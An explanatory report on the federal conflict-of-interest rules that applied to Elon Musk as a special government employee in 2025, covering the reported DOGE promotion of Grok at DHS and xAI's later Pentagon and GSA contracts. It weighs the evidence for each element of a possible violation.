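# Elon Musk's government role and the conflict-of-interest questions around xAI's federal business

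## Musk's temporary government post and the conflict-of-interest rules it carried

Elon Musk served in the second Trump administration as a temporary, unpaid federal official from the inauguration on January 20, 2025 until the end of May. In practice he led the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House project to cut federal spending, staff and contracts. Despite its name, it was not a cabinet department. Musk kept his businesses throughout, including the rocket and satellite company SpaceX, the carmaker Tesla, the social network X and the artificial intelligence company xAI, which he founded in 2023. xAI, which became a subsidiary of SpaceX in February 2026 and has since changed its name, makes the chatbot Grok and the AI models behind it. In 2025 xAI was looking for federal customers while Musk was helping to decide what federal agencies should stop paying for.

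### What a special government employee is

Federal law classifies people in Musk's position as special government employees. Section 202 of title 18 of the U.S. Code defines them as people the government takes on, with or without pay, for temporary work of no more than 130 days in any 365-day period. Congress created the category in 1962, in the same act that produced the present conflict-of-interest statute. It wanted to help agencies recruit scientists, doctors and executives for occasional work, since few of them would give up a career or sell a business to advise the government for a few weeks.

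Congress relaxed some rules for special government employees and kept others. For example, a private employer may not top up a regular official's pay for government work, but the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* exempts special government employees from that ban. Musk's status did not require him to sell shares or resign as a chief executive. *White House confirms Elon Musk is a ‘special government employee’* (Rogelberg, 2025) notes that heads of public companies who join the government full-time usually do resign.

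The post also let Musk keep his finances private. The White House confirmed his status as a special government employee on February 3, 2025. Rogelberg explained in Fortune the next day that such employees must disclose their finances publicly only if they work more than 60 days and earn above a certain level. Musk took no salary. Special government employees who don't meet both conditions file a confidential report, Form 450, which lists assets, income, debts and gifts for ethics officials to check. A fact sheet from Rep. Larson's office, promoting a bill to change the rule, acknowledged that current law did not require Musk to file publicly. Defense One's *Ethics concerns surround Musk's dual role as defense CEO, federal employee* reported that the government's ethics databases showed no Form 450 from him in early February. New filers generally have 30 days, so the form may not have been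 due yet.

Rogelberg found no explicit penalty for exceeding the 130-day limit. She quoted a March 2024 Commerce Department ethics briefing, which advised that someone who unexpectedly works longer keeps the status for the rest of the year, and that the appointing official should reconsider it for the following year.

### The conflict-of-interest statute

The main criminal provision, 18 U.S.C. 208, explicitly covers special government employees. The Office of Government Ethics, which writes the ethics rules for the executive branch, describes it in *18 U.S.C. § 208* (1994) as a ban on taking part personally and substantially in a particular government matter that will affect one's own financial interests. Most of these terms have technical meanings.

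The U.S. Code lists decision, approval, disapproval, recommendation, advice and investigation as forms of participation, and adds "or otherwise". Because advice is on the list, an official with no power to sign a contract can still commit the offense. Purchasing regulations define "personally and substantially" for procurement in wording close to that of the general ethics rules. The *FAR Overhaul*, the 2025 plain-language rewrite of those regulations, includes active supervision of a subordinate in personal participation. Substantial participation requires more than formal responsibility or knowledge of the matter, though approving a single critical step can be enough. Supervision is therefore an important question for the leader of a team spread across many agencies. If a DOGE staff member pushed an agency toward a Musk company's product, Musk's liability would depend on whether he directed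 or actively oversaw the push.

The term "particular matter" covers contracts, applications, claims and investigations. Under Office of Government Ethics regulations, it also covers any decision focused on specific people or on an identifiable group, such as a single industry. It does not cover broad policy that affects a large and varied population. A particular matter need not have named parties. Congress limited the term to matters with named parties for Interior Department staff in 1988, but repealed the change a year later.

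The rule covers the official's own financial interests and those of a spouse, a minor child and any organization that the official serves as officer, director or employee. xAI's interests therefore counted as Musk's on two grounds, because he both owned and ran the company. The official must also know of the interest, and as xAI's founder Musk almost certainly did.

Most accounts of the conflict-of-interest statute include the phrase "direct and predictable effect", which comes from the regulations, not the text that Congress passed. An effect is direct if there is a close causal link between the government's action and the financial effect, without a chain of speculative or independent events in between. It is predictable if there is a real possibility that it will happen. The amount of money involved is irrelevant.

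In a hypothetical case, a temporary adviser at the Department of Agriculture owns a company that makes soil sensors. The adviser tells a purchasing officer who is about to choose a supplier that the company's sensors are the best available, and the officer orders $200,000 worth. The adviser has broken the statute, even if the sensors are the best and someone else signed the order. If the adviser had never discussed sensors with anyone and the officer had picked the company after an ordinary competition, the adviser would have made the same money without committing an offense. Recommending that farm programs in general rely on better data would not be an offense either, because that is broad policy and any resulting sale is speculative.

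To prove a violation of section 208, a prosecutor needs evidence of what the official did; a contract for the official's company is not enough by itself.

An official can also get a waiver. For the ordinary kind, the official must describe the matter, fully disclose the interest, and receive in advance a written finding that the interest is not substantial enough to be likely to affect the integrity of his service. That finding would be hard to make about a founder's stake in his own company. Special government employees on federal advisory committees can get a waiver under a looser standard. The appointing official need only review the person's financial disclosure report and certify that the need for the person's services outweighs the potential conflict. For White House staff, a 1989 executive order, as amended, delegates the President's waiver power to the White House Counsel.

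Agencies must release waivers on request, with some redactions, but the statute does not require agencies to announce them. Richard Painter, a government-ethics expert and former White House lawyer, told Defense One that President Trump could waive the law for Musk, though such waivers were very rare. He said the White House should publicly disclose any waiver.

Under 18 U.S.C. 216, a violation carries up to a year in prison, or up to five years if it is willful. The Attorney General can instead sue, under the lower civil standard of proof, for up to $50,000 per violation or the amount the official received for the prohibited conduct, whichever is greater. Only the Justice Department can bring these cases. The Office of Government Ethics has no prosecutors, and the statute gives competitors and taxpayers no right to sue. Cases are uncommon. TRAC, a research organization that compiles federal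 enforcement records, lists two prosecutions in fiscal year 2026 in *Acts affecting a personal financial interest*. After a conviction, an agency may also cancel the contracts involved and recover its money from the company.

### Ethics regulations, post-employment limits and the procurement rule

Conduct that falls short of a crime can still violate the Standards of Ethical Conduct, federal regulations in 5 CFR part 2635. Under the rule on appearances, an official should stay out of a matter in which his company is a party if a reasonable person who knew the facts would question his impartiality, unless his agency authorizes him to take part. Another rule bars officials from using public office for private gain, including by endorsing a product. If an official urges colleagues to try his company's software for free, the effect on his finances may be too uncertain for a criminal case under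 section 208, but he may still have endorsed a product. DOGE's use of Grok raises this kind of question. The usual sanction is discipline, up to dismissal, by the official's employer, which for Musk was the White House.

The standards also prohibit using nonpublic government information for private benefit, and a procurement integrity law makes it an offense to pass on or obtain a competitor's confidential bid before an award. The *FAR Overhaul* counts special government employees among the officials that law covers. The rule was relevant to Musk because he owned companies that bid on federal work and his staff could see inside agency payment systems.

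Under 18 U.S.C. 207, a former official may not contact the government on someone else's behalf, with the intent to influence it, about a specific contract or similar matter on which he worked personally and substantially. That ban lasts as long as the matter does. A two-year ban covers matters that were only under his responsibility in his last year. Senior officials also face a one-year ban on lobbying their old agency, which applies to a special government employee only after at least 60 days of service. These limits apply to the former official personally, so they don't stop his company from bidding or its other employees from contacting the government.

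The rule people cite most often about Musk is section 3.601 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rulebook. It forbids a contracting officer to knowingly award a contract to a government employee, or to a business that government employees own or substantially own or control. Pringle (2025), in *The person ruling on Elon Musk’s DOGE conflicts of interest is…Elon Musk*, quoted this prohibition and described a single exception, for needs no other contractor can meet. Read that way, the rule would seem to have blocked any new contract for SpaceX or xAI while Musk was in office.

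But the rule has a second paragraph. Special government employees who serve as experts, advisers, consultants or advisory committee members do not count as government employees for this purpose, unless

- the contract arises directly out of their government work,
- their government role puts them in a position to influence the award, or
- the government determines that some other conflict of interest exists.

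This partial exception remains in the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *3.601 Policy*, effective March 13, 2026, and the overhaul text repeats it almost word for word. In *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 3*, Koses (2025) instructed buyers at the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchasing terms for the whole government, to follow the overhaul text from November 3, 2025. On June 23, 2026, regulators proposed a rule to put the overhaul into the permanent regulations. That rule would also keep the conflict-of-interest provisions, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Proposed RFO Rule Would Create Procurement Integrity-Specific Process*.

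Whether the exception covered Musk is much less clear. It is limited to people in advisory roles, and Painter thought in February 2025 that Musk had already gone beyond one. Under the second condition, an official only has to be in a position to influence an award, and the head of a project that reviewed contracts across the government arguably was in that position for a great many of them. However, the rule is addressed to contracting officers and contains no penalty for the owner, and an agency head can authorize an award anyway for a compelling reason. The rule also covers only new awards to current employees, so it stopped applying to Musk's companies when he left at the end of May.

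### The White House position and its critics

The White House maintained from the start that Musk was following the law. Press secretary Karoline Leavitt told Fortune that he had "abided by all applicable federal laws". Pringle reported that a journalist at a February 5, 2025 briefing asked what the administration had done to prevent conflicts of interest. Leavitt repeated Trump's answer from earlier that week, that if Musk came across a conflict in the contracts and funding DOGE was overseeing, "Elon will excuse himself from those contracts."

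Recusal, the practice of standing aside from a matter because of a personal interest in it, begins with the individual official throughout the federal government, so relying on Musk to recuse himself was less unusual than news coverage made it seem. The ethics rules generally don't require a written notice. Usually, though, an ethics officer has the official's disclosure report and can flag possible conflicts in advance, and the public can also read top officials' reports. Leavitt described no such check on Musk. Painter doubted that any ethics lawyer was following Musk around to make sure he complied, and warned that he might face criminal prosecution if he didn't recuse himself. Any prosecution would have had to come from the Justice Department of the administration he was serving.

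Rogelberg reported that Trump offered a different assurance, that Musk "can't do and won't do anything without our approval". That assurance concerns political control, and presidential approval of a decision does not excuse a violation of section 208, which requires disclosure and a written waiver beforehand.

Painter saw one way around the administration. Someone with standing to sue might persuade a judge that Musk was not really working as a special government employee and that his financial disclosure should therefore be public. That would have opened his finances to scrutiny, but the administration would still have decided whether to prosecute.

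Democrats in Congress tried to change the rules. In February 2025 Rep. Mark Pocan of Wisconsin announced a bill to cancel federal contracts held by special government employees. He likened it to existing bans for members of Congress and many federal employees (Pocan, 2025, *Pocan to Introduce ELON MUSK Act to Ban Federal Govt Contracts*). He introduced the bill on April 8 with 13 cosponsors. The *ELON MUSK Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) would prohibit special government employees from entering into, or benefiting from, any part of a federal contract or agreement, and would terminate the contracts they held on the day it became law. A week later Sen. Elizabeth Warren and Rep. Melanie Stansbury announced the SEER Act, a separate bill that would set stricter ethics rules for all special government employees (Office of Senator Warren, 2025).

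Pocan's version had appeal because it would have replaced case-by-case judgments about recusal with a flat prohibition. But it contained no exemptions, so an engineer who advised an agency for ten days a year could have lost an unrelated federal contract, and agencies could have lost the advice. The termination clause also left a gap because it covered only contracts "held by" the employee, and the parties to the SpaceX and xAI contracts are the companies, not Musk personally. The House sent the bill to its Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. In June 2026, PolicySoup's legislative tracking page, *ELON MUSK Act*, still listed it there, without a vote.

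## The use of Grok in federal agencies while Musk was in government

Whether an official violated the conflict-of-interest statute depends on what that official personally did. Most of the public evidence about Grok in federal agencies before June 2025 comes from anonymous sources, and nearly all of it is about DOGE staff rather than Musk himself.

### Early reports

The first public sign that federal agencies might be using Grok was a chatbot called the "Department of Government Efficiency AI Assistant", which ran on xAI's Grok-2 model. In February 2025 The American Bazaar reported that it was hosted on the personal website of Christopher Stanley, SpaceX's head of security engineering, who also worked for DOGE at the White House. The chatbot went offline soon after journalists found it. It may have been an experiment that DOGE never used in its work.

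On April 16, 48 House Democrats wrote to Russell Vought, director of the White House budget office, to ask whether DOGE had used xAI's models, whether Grok had first gone through federal procurement, and whether anyone had trained it on nonpublic government data (Office of Representative Beyer, 2025). That same month, one person with direct knowledge told Reuters that DOGE had "heavily" deployed Grok in its cost-cutting, according to *Musk's DOGE using AI to snoop on federal workers, sources say*, a Reuters story reprinted by KSL. Reuters could not establish how DOGE was using Grok.

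DOGE also used AI models from companies other than Musk's. The technology site ITC.ua reported that DOGE used Meta's Llama 2 for a review of federal workers in January 2025, and that it also worked with GSAi, a chatbot that ran on models from Anthropic and Meta.

### The Reuters investigation of May 2025

Reuters published a fuller account on May 23, a week before Musk left, and Pakistan Today reprinted it as *Musk’s DOGE expanding his Grok AI in US government, raising conflict concerns*. The account cites three people familiar with the matter, but they did not all describe the same thing.

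Only one of them, who knew about DOGE's activities, said the team was using a customized version of Grok to get through government data faster. "They ask questions, get it to prepare reports, give data analysis," this person said. The other two said that over the previous two months DOGE staff had told officials at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to use Grok, although the department had not approved it. One of these two said DOGE staff wanted it used across the whole department.

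Reuters said it could not determine what data DOGE had put into Grok, how the customized system worked, whether the government would have paid for it and how much, or whether DHS staff followed DOGE's instructions.

Reuters also reported a wider DOGE push to use AI, which two other sources said DOGE staffers Kyle Schutt and Edward Coristine were leading. The sources said DOGE staff had tried to get into DHS employees' email and had ordered staff to train AI to spot messages suggesting disloyalty to Trump's agenda. Reuters could not establish that Grok was involved in this.

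A DHS spokesperson said, "DOGE hasn't pushed any employees to use any particular tools or products," and did not answer further questions. This denial contradicts what the two sources said about DHS, but it does not address whether DOGE used Grok for its own analysis. The Defense Department said that nobody had "directed" its DOGE team to use any AI tool, including Grok. Musk, the White House and xAI did not respond to Reuters.

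DHS changed its AI policy in the same month, May 2025. *DHS's Responsible Use of Generative AI Tools* (Boyce, 2024) described the old policy, which let employees use commercial chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude on publicly available information only. The department was also launching an internal chatbot, DHSChat, for about 19,000 headquarters employees. The two DHS sources told Reuters that officials abruptly cut off all commercial AI tools because they suspected that workers had used them with sensitive data. The Coast Guard, which is part of DHS, confirmed the ban on the record in June, when *Coast Guard updates policy on using Generative AI tools* (Murray, 2025) told members that a new DHS policy no longer let them use commercial tools for work.

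A ban on all commercial tools at DHS should have kept Grok out, which makes it less likely that the department used it regularly. But Reuters could not determine whether the ban stopped DOGE from promoting Grok there, and the ban came after most of the two months in which the pressure allegedly took place.

### What xAI could have gained

Critics of the arrangement had three different benefits in mind, and the evidence for each is different.

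Payment is the simplest way xAI could have benefited. Reuters' sources said the government would have to pay xAI if federal employees officially got access to Grok. No evidence has emerged that any agency paid for Grok while Musk was in office, and xAI's agreements with the Pentagon and GSA came after he left. Unpaid use could still have helped xAI, a newcomer competing with OpenAI and Anthropic, because officials who already know a product may be more willing to buy it later, though this kind of advantage is hard to measure.

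A second possible benefit was access to nonpublic contracting data. Experts told Reuters that Musk could get valuable information about agencies his companies do business with. There is good evidence that DOGE staff had access to sensitive systems. The Daily Herald reported that in April 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that the Treasury Department had let a DOGE employee into its payment systems without following its own security rules. Payment records can reveal what the government pays a competitor. But there is no public evidence that such data reached Musk's companies, through Grok or otherwise. DOGE staff with access to the records could have passed them on without a chatbot, but Grok added a way for data to reach xAI without anyone deciding to send it.

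The third concern is training data. AI companies can add what users type to the text they use to train and improve their models. xAI said on its website that it might monitor Grok users for "specific business purposes". Albert Fox Cahn, who directed the privacy group Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, feared that government data would leak back to the company.

Whether government data could leak to xAI depends largely on where the customized Grok ran, which Reuters could not determine. If it ran on xAI's servers, the company would have received every question and attached file, and only contract terms or privacy settings would have stopped it from keeping them. If it ran on government-controlled computers, xAI might have received nothing. ITC.ua noted that in January 2025 Grok was available only as a closed, proprietary system, so DOGE probably could not have downloaded and run it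 without xAI's help.

The Daily Beast reported an unnamed insider's claim that, before Trump's election, Musk had floated replacing federal workers with Grok and building an AI system from government data. If true, the claim would suggest a motive, but it is not evidence that xAI trained a model on federal records.

### Painter's argument and the elements of the offense

Richard Painter, a former White House ethics lawyer, told Reuters that Musk could have violated the conflict-of-interest statute if he was directly involved in decisions to use Grok. He said that if DOGE staff pushed Grok without Musk's involvement, perhaps to win his favor, it would be ethically problematic but would not violate the statute.

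GAO's *DOGE Information on Personnel and Ethics Activities* (2026) later set out some of the relevant facts about Musk's position. Those facts and the press reports support some elements of the offense much better than others.

| Element | What the evidence supports | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A covered official | GAO identifies Musk as a special government employee in the White House Office | Nothing |
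| A financial interest that he knew about | Musk founded, owned and ran xAI | Nothing |
| A particular matter | Two sources describe a push for one company's product at one department | Documents; DHS denies the push |
| A direct and predictable effect on that interest | Official access would have required payment, according to Reuters' sources | A price, an order or a license |
| Personal and substantial participation | Musk led DOGE in practice | Any order, advice or approval from Musk concerning Grok |
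| No valid waiver | Ethics officials told GAO they had received no White House waivers that required their review | Confirmation from the White House that none existed |

The missing price may not be a serious obstacle to prosecution, because the test is whether a financial effect was a real possibility when the official acted. A prosecutor would not necessarily have to show that a sale followed. Telling a large department to adopt a paid product might be enough.

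The most serious gap in the evidence is Musk's own participation, because no source in either Reuters story described him ordering, recommending or approving the use of Grok. Staff conduct can count against a leader who actively supervises it, but DOGE's structure makes supervision hard to establish from titles alone. GAO found that Musk advised on the work of the U.S. DOGE Service, the White House unit at the center of the project, but administration officials said he held no position in it. An official of the unit testified that only its acting administrator had authority over its other employees. Amy Gleason held that post from February 18, 2025. Trump, however, publicly called Musk the leader of the overall effort.

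A message from Musk telling staff to get Grok into DHS would establish that he took part, whatever the formal reporting lines were, and his approval of a plan to do so probably would too. Without such evidence, it remains possible that an engineer who knew and liked Grok, or who wanted to please Musk, did everything the sources described without Musk taking part.

Stanley also worked for SpaceX, but that job did not in itself give him a stake in xAI's sales, because xAI was separate from SpaceX until February 2026.

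Painter told Reuters that the White House should stop such conduct by staff even if nobody could prosecute it, and said it gave "the appearance of self-dealing". Cary Coglianese, an expert on federal regulation and ethics at the University of Pennsylvania, said access to federal information could give xAI an advantage over other would-be contractors.

The concern about appearances is persuasive even if Musk never mentioned Grok to his staff. DOGE had overseen the firing of thousands of federal workers, so an official who heard from DOGE staff that the department should use Grok had an obvious reason to comply. Rival companies had no way to know whether their products were being considered fairly. DOGE's use of Meta's and Anthropic's models is some evidence against a general policy of favoring xAI, but it does not rebut the specific claim about DHS.

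### Senator Warren's letter and report

On May 28, five days after the Reuters story, Sen. Elizabeth Warren wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about how the Pentagon buys AI. According to her office's *Warren Questions Hegseth on DoD AI Contracting, Pushes for Competition* (2025), the letter asked how the department would avoid dependence on a single supplier, protect government data and promote competition, with answers due by June 11. Warren noted that new White House guidance on competition in AI purchasing exempted national security systems. A bill by Warren and Republican Sen. Eric Schmitt would have set similar rules for the Pentagon.

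In *US senator calls for AI competition in Pentagon contracting*, Taylor and Ulmer connected Warren's letter to Grok's spread in government, which they had been covering for Reuters. Warren's summary of the letter mentions neither Musk nor Grok, and its questions would apply equally to Microsoft or Google. The letter was about procurement policy and did not accuse xAI of anything.

Warren's next publication was an accusation. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Special Interests over the Public Interest* (2025), released on June 3, lists 130 actions that benefited Musk or raised ethical questions, one for each day that a special government employee may serve. Five of them name xAI or Grok:

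- Musk and DOGE pushed agencies to rely more on AI, which could profit xAI.
- The administration planned staff cuts at the Environmental Protection Agency after the agency had investigated an xAI site in Tennessee for air pollution.
- Agencies were increasingly using Grok to analyze federal data, and xAI was training it on government data.
- Musk lobbied a House committee on the AI industry's energy needs.
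- xAI got onto a shortlist of companies that could buy chips under a deal between the U.S. and the United Arab Emirates, after Musk had reportedly tried to derail any deal that left xAI out.

The item on Grok's training states as fact that Grok "is being trained on government data," but in the May 23 Reuters story it links to, experts said only that this could happen. The other four items describe possible benefits to xAI or the timing of events, and none gives evidence that Musk made a decision about Grok in an agency.

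The report says on its first page, "Not every action listed below represents a violation of federal law." It says other actions may have violated the conflict-of-interest statute, bribery laws or the rules against using public office for private gain, but it does not sort the 130 items into those groups. The last two items are complaints that Musk had not published a financial disclosure or told the public whether he had a waiver.

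### Official scrutiny since then

No inspector general, court or prosecutor appears to have examined whether Musk took part in decisions about Grok. Official inquiries into DOGE have mostly concerned access to data. In February 2025, the Treasury's inspector general announced an audit of payment-system security (Fortune, 2025). The inspector general of the Office of Personnel Management looked into a new data system there, according to NewsNation's *OPM inspector general investigating DOGE emails, access to agency data*. Lawsuits against DOGE have sought its records and challenged its access to databases.

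Office of Government Ethics officials told GAO that they contacted the White House in March and April 2025 to follow up on congressional inquiries about possible ethics issues involving Musk and other DOGE personnel. The White House ethics official replied that their office had improved its processes, and the Office of Government Ethics considered the matters closed. This was before Reuters reported the alleged push at DHS.

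In June 2026, advocacy and labor groups were still asking Congress to investigate DOGE's conflicts of interest and its use of AI, according to *Calls grow for Congress to investigate DOGE months after its shutdown* (Office of Representative John Larson, 2026).

GAO's review, published in August 2026, covered the positions, ethics training and financial disclosures of DOGE personnel. The White House did not provide the disclosures, and Musk did not respond to two letters that GAO sent to Tesla offices. DHS, where the alleged push for Grok took place, sent GAO its documents on July 24, too late for GAO to use in the report.

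## How xAI's federal contracts proceeded after Musk left

### The Pentagon award of July 14, 2025

About six weeks after Musk left government, the Pentagon announced contracts with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The companies were to help the military develop "agentic" workflows, in which AI carries out multi-step tasks instead of only answering questions (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). xAI then unveiled Grok for Government, a product line for U.S. agencies.

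Each contract would pay at least $2 million and at most $200 million, the figure used in headlines. Anything above the minimum depended on how the work went. Even the full amount would have been small for xAI, whose valuation had reached $200 billion by September 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies* (2025). The contract was probably worth more to xAI as a way into the Pentagon.

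How xAI came to be one of the four is still unexplained. Glenn Parham was a technical lead for generative AI in the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which announced the awards, and he helped negotiate its deals. He told NBC News that planning began in October 2024, under President Biden, and that he worked on it for about five months before taking a government buyout in March 2025. He said there had been no discussions with xAI or X before he left. "It kind of came out of nowhere," he said of the award, according to *Musk's xAI was a late addition*, NBC News Clone's adapted copy of NBC's July 2025 story.

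Parham was well placed to know what his own office had planned, but he might not have heard about a conversation between Musk and a senior political appointee, and he could not say what happened after he left.

Someone added xAI between March and mid-July, a period that covers Musk's last months in office and the six weeks after. If officials chose xAI in April or May and Musk had recommended it to them, he would have taken part in a matter that affected his own company while the conflict-of-interest statute still covered him. If they first considered xAI in June, only the narrower post-employment limits applied to his actions. No public document gives the date of the decision, and no evidence has emerged that Musk discussed the contract with anyone at the Pentagon.

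NBC itself also commented that xAI lacked the reputation or track record that typically leads to lucrative government contracts. Parham's criticism was that, as of March, xAI had not gone through the government's software authorization review, which had taken Anthropic and OpenAI more than a year each. He expected xAI to need much longer than its rivals to get its models into government systems.

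The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office did not answer NBC's written questions about why it chose xAI. Days before the announcement, Grok had posted a series of antisemitic messages on X and called itself "MechaHitler". The Pentagon explained to NBC why it had kept the company, saying that several frontier models had produced "questionable outputs" and that it would manage such risks during the prototype stage. It said each company would need authorization for whatever networks its models ran on.

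There was also a reasonable case for including xAI. Grok scored highly on some benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions written by specialists. Morgan Plummer, policy director of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the department benefits from working with as many organizations as possible. But the AI critic Gary Marcus called Grok "probably the least safe of these systems". Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, worried that a commander might receive a daily report containing invented facts. Senate Minority Leader Chuck Schumer called the contract "wrong" and "dangerous".

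xAI's three rivals received the same floor and ceiling, which makes it hard to argue that the Pentagon gave xAI a richer deal. But equal terms don't explain how xAI got a place at all. If Parham is right that the original plan did not include the company, being added was itself the benefit.

Senator Warren took up the question on September 10, 2025, in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. According to her office's *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract* (2025), she asked for answers by September 24 to five questions:

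1. Did officials ever discuss the contract with Musk while he was a special government employee?
2. Did the contract go through a "DOGE review"?
3. What work was xAI to do?
4. How did the department plan to use Grok in its operations?
5. Who would be accountable for operational or security failures that Grok caused?

The first question concerns Musk's personal participation, which the public evidence has never established. Warren said the circumstances raised questions about whether he had received "inappropriate or undue consideration", but offered no evidence that he had. No answer from the Pentagon has become public. In a letter of July 6, 2026, about later AI agreements, Warren (2026) still complained of the department's "continued refusal to provide Congress or the public with answers".

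### GSA's listing, delisting and 42-cent agreement

More is known about xAI's dealings with GSA, the government's central purchasing agency. GSA keeps a schedule, a list of pre-approved products and terms that any agency can use to buy. A listing saves agencies much of the work of arranging a purchase, but it doesn't commit them to buy anything.

GSA employees met xAI representatives on June 4, 2025, within a week of Musk's departure. A source told the trade publication FedScoop that Musk did not attend (*Grok for Government appears stalled for now*). FedScoop also found an xAI service agreement on the website of Carahsoft, which resells technology to the government. The file contained the phrase "GSA Approved 6.26.25", and the text included changes that suppliers sometimes make for government customers. In July, xAI announced that Grok was on the GSA schedule.

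The arrangement then failed. In August GSA approved OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as vendors and launched USAi, a platform where agencies can try AI models, but did not include Grok on it. Carahsoft's website stopped listing xAI's federal offering and kept only one for state and local governments. Two sources told Wired they believed xAI had lost a deal like those of its rivals because of Grok's antisemitic posts. xAI had apologized for the posts and blamed a change to its code.

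GSA never confirmed that explanation. It told FedScoop that the absence of a model was not a final decision and that it was treating all companies equally. Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, said his staff still had to evaluate Grok 3 and Grok 4 and take the results to a safety board.

Musk's public quarrel with Trump, which began in early June, is another possible reason for the delay. But the approval date on the service agreement is about three weeks after the quarrel began. The deal stalled shortly after the posts, so they seem more likely to have caused it.

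In late August the White House apparently intervened. Josh Gruenbaum, who headed GSA's Federal Acquisition Service, emailed colleagues that "Grok/xAI needs to go back on the schedule ASAP per the WH". He wanted all the products GSA had listed before, "3 & 4", restored and asked someone to contact Carahsoft immediately. Wired obtained and published the emails, and Engadget's *The White House reportedly ordered xAI's Grok to be approved* recounted them. Carahsoft's contract soon included xAI again, and Grok 3 and Grok 4 went on sale on GSA Advantage, the agency's online store.

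This email is the best evidence of political involvement in xAI's federal sales. The phrase "go back" supports FedScoop's finding that GSA had already approved Grok once. Gruenbaum did not say who at the White House had given the instruction, or why. Musk had been out of office for three months, so the email is not evidence that he misused his government post. If he asked the White House for help that summer, he did so as a private businessman, and the conflict-of-interest statute would not have applied.

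It is unclear whether the instruction came before GSA had finished its safety checks. In September a GSA official told FedScoop that the agency's AI safety team had tested both models for systemic bias and tried to reproduce the reported problems. The office of the chief data officer then decided that Grok 4 could be used within the team's guidelines, according to FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*. The official gave no date for that decision. GSA may also not have required the tests for a schedule listing, because Whitman had described them as the way models got onto GSA's own platform, USAi. Grok was still not on USAi when FedScoop reported the September deal.

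On September 25, GSA announced that an entire agency could buy 18 months of access to Grok for 42 cents. The price includes Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast, introductory training and help from xAI engineers. Agencies can upgrade to enterprise subscriptions for more features, higher usage limits and versions aligned with federal and military security standards. GSA gave no price for those subscriptions.

FedScoop reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were each charging $1 per agency per year, or $1.50 over 18 months. Microsoft, Meta and Google had also agreed to prices below a dollar. GSA called xAI's offer its cheapest and longest AI agreement so far.

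The differences in price hardly matter, since a hundred agencies would pay xAI $42 in total. Like its competitors, xAI was charging almost nothing in the hope of selling more later. The offer ends in March 2027, and agencies that depend on Grok by then will have to decide how much they are willing to pay for it. Critics saw the same commercial advantage in DOGE's earlier unpaid use of Grok, but GSA negotiated this offer openly and gave xAI's rivals similar deals.

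More than 30 advocacy organizations had objected in a letter to the White House budget office, arguing that using Grok contradicted the administration's policy against "ideological bias" in AI. In GSA's announcement, Musk thanked Trump for opening every federal agency to xAI's models.

### Military networks and America.gov

xAI's military business grew quickly over the following year. On December 22, 2025, the Department of War, as the Trump administration now calls the Defense Department, agreed to add Grok to GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform. In *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI*, the department planned to make Grok available in early 2026 to all 3 million military and civilian personnel. They would be able to use it with information that is sensitive but not classified.

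Grok launched on GenAI.mil on August 31, 2026, months late. Parham had been right that authorization would take xAI a long time, but MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reported that the Department of War added a military version of ChatGPT to the platform on the same day. According to the department, GenAI.mil had more than 1.7 million users by then, but that figure covers the whole platform, which had offered Google's Gemini since December 2025. The department has not published a figure for Grok.

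In February 2026, a defense official confirmed that xAI had signed an agreement to let the military use Grok in classified systems, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). Until then, Anthropic's Claude had been the only model available on those systems. The Pentagon wanted AI companies to permit "all lawful" uses of their models. xAI agreed, but Anthropic refused because it wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

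The Pentagon wanted an alternative to Anthropic, and xAI agreed to conditions that Anthropic had rejected. These business reasons could explain xAI's progress without Musk's time in government being a factor. But they cannot explain the July 2025 award, when the Pentagon gave both companies contracts on equal terms.

As the dispute with Anthropic worsened, Trump told agencies in February to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth said he would designate it a "supply-chain risk". In late August a judge ruled the designation unlawful, according to *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

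On May 1, 2026, the Department of War announced agreements with eight companies to use their technology on classified networks. *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, alongside OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Oracle and Reflection. The number of companies is evidence against xAI having had a privileged position, but the terms are not public. Warren asked in her July letter for the full contracts and for any differences between xAI's February terms and the terms of the agreement announced in May.

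Warren had also objected to Grok's classified access in March, citing reports that the National Security Agency and GSA had raised concerns about Grok (Warren, 2026). If the reports about GSA are accurate, some of its officials still had doubts about a product the agency had been offering across the government for months.

The government gave its most detailed public account of Grok's military role in a pollution case. The NAACP is suing xAI over gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, that power data centers running Grok. It says xAI operates the turbines without the required air permits. E&E News' *Trump DOJ supports Musk-owned data center in suit by NAACP* reported that the Justice Department urged the court on June 15, 2026, to dismiss the suit, arguing that Grok and its data centers were crucial to national security. In a statement included in the filing, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's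 chief digital and AI officer, said that Grok was one of four AI models supporting critical missions on Secret and Top Secret networks, including recent strikes against Iran, according to The Decoder.

Stanley was in a position to know how important Grok was, but the government also had a reason to stress its importance, because the government's argument depended on it. The filing does show that xAI's military work was bringing it a benefit beyond payment, the Justice Department's help in a private lawsuit about its power supply.

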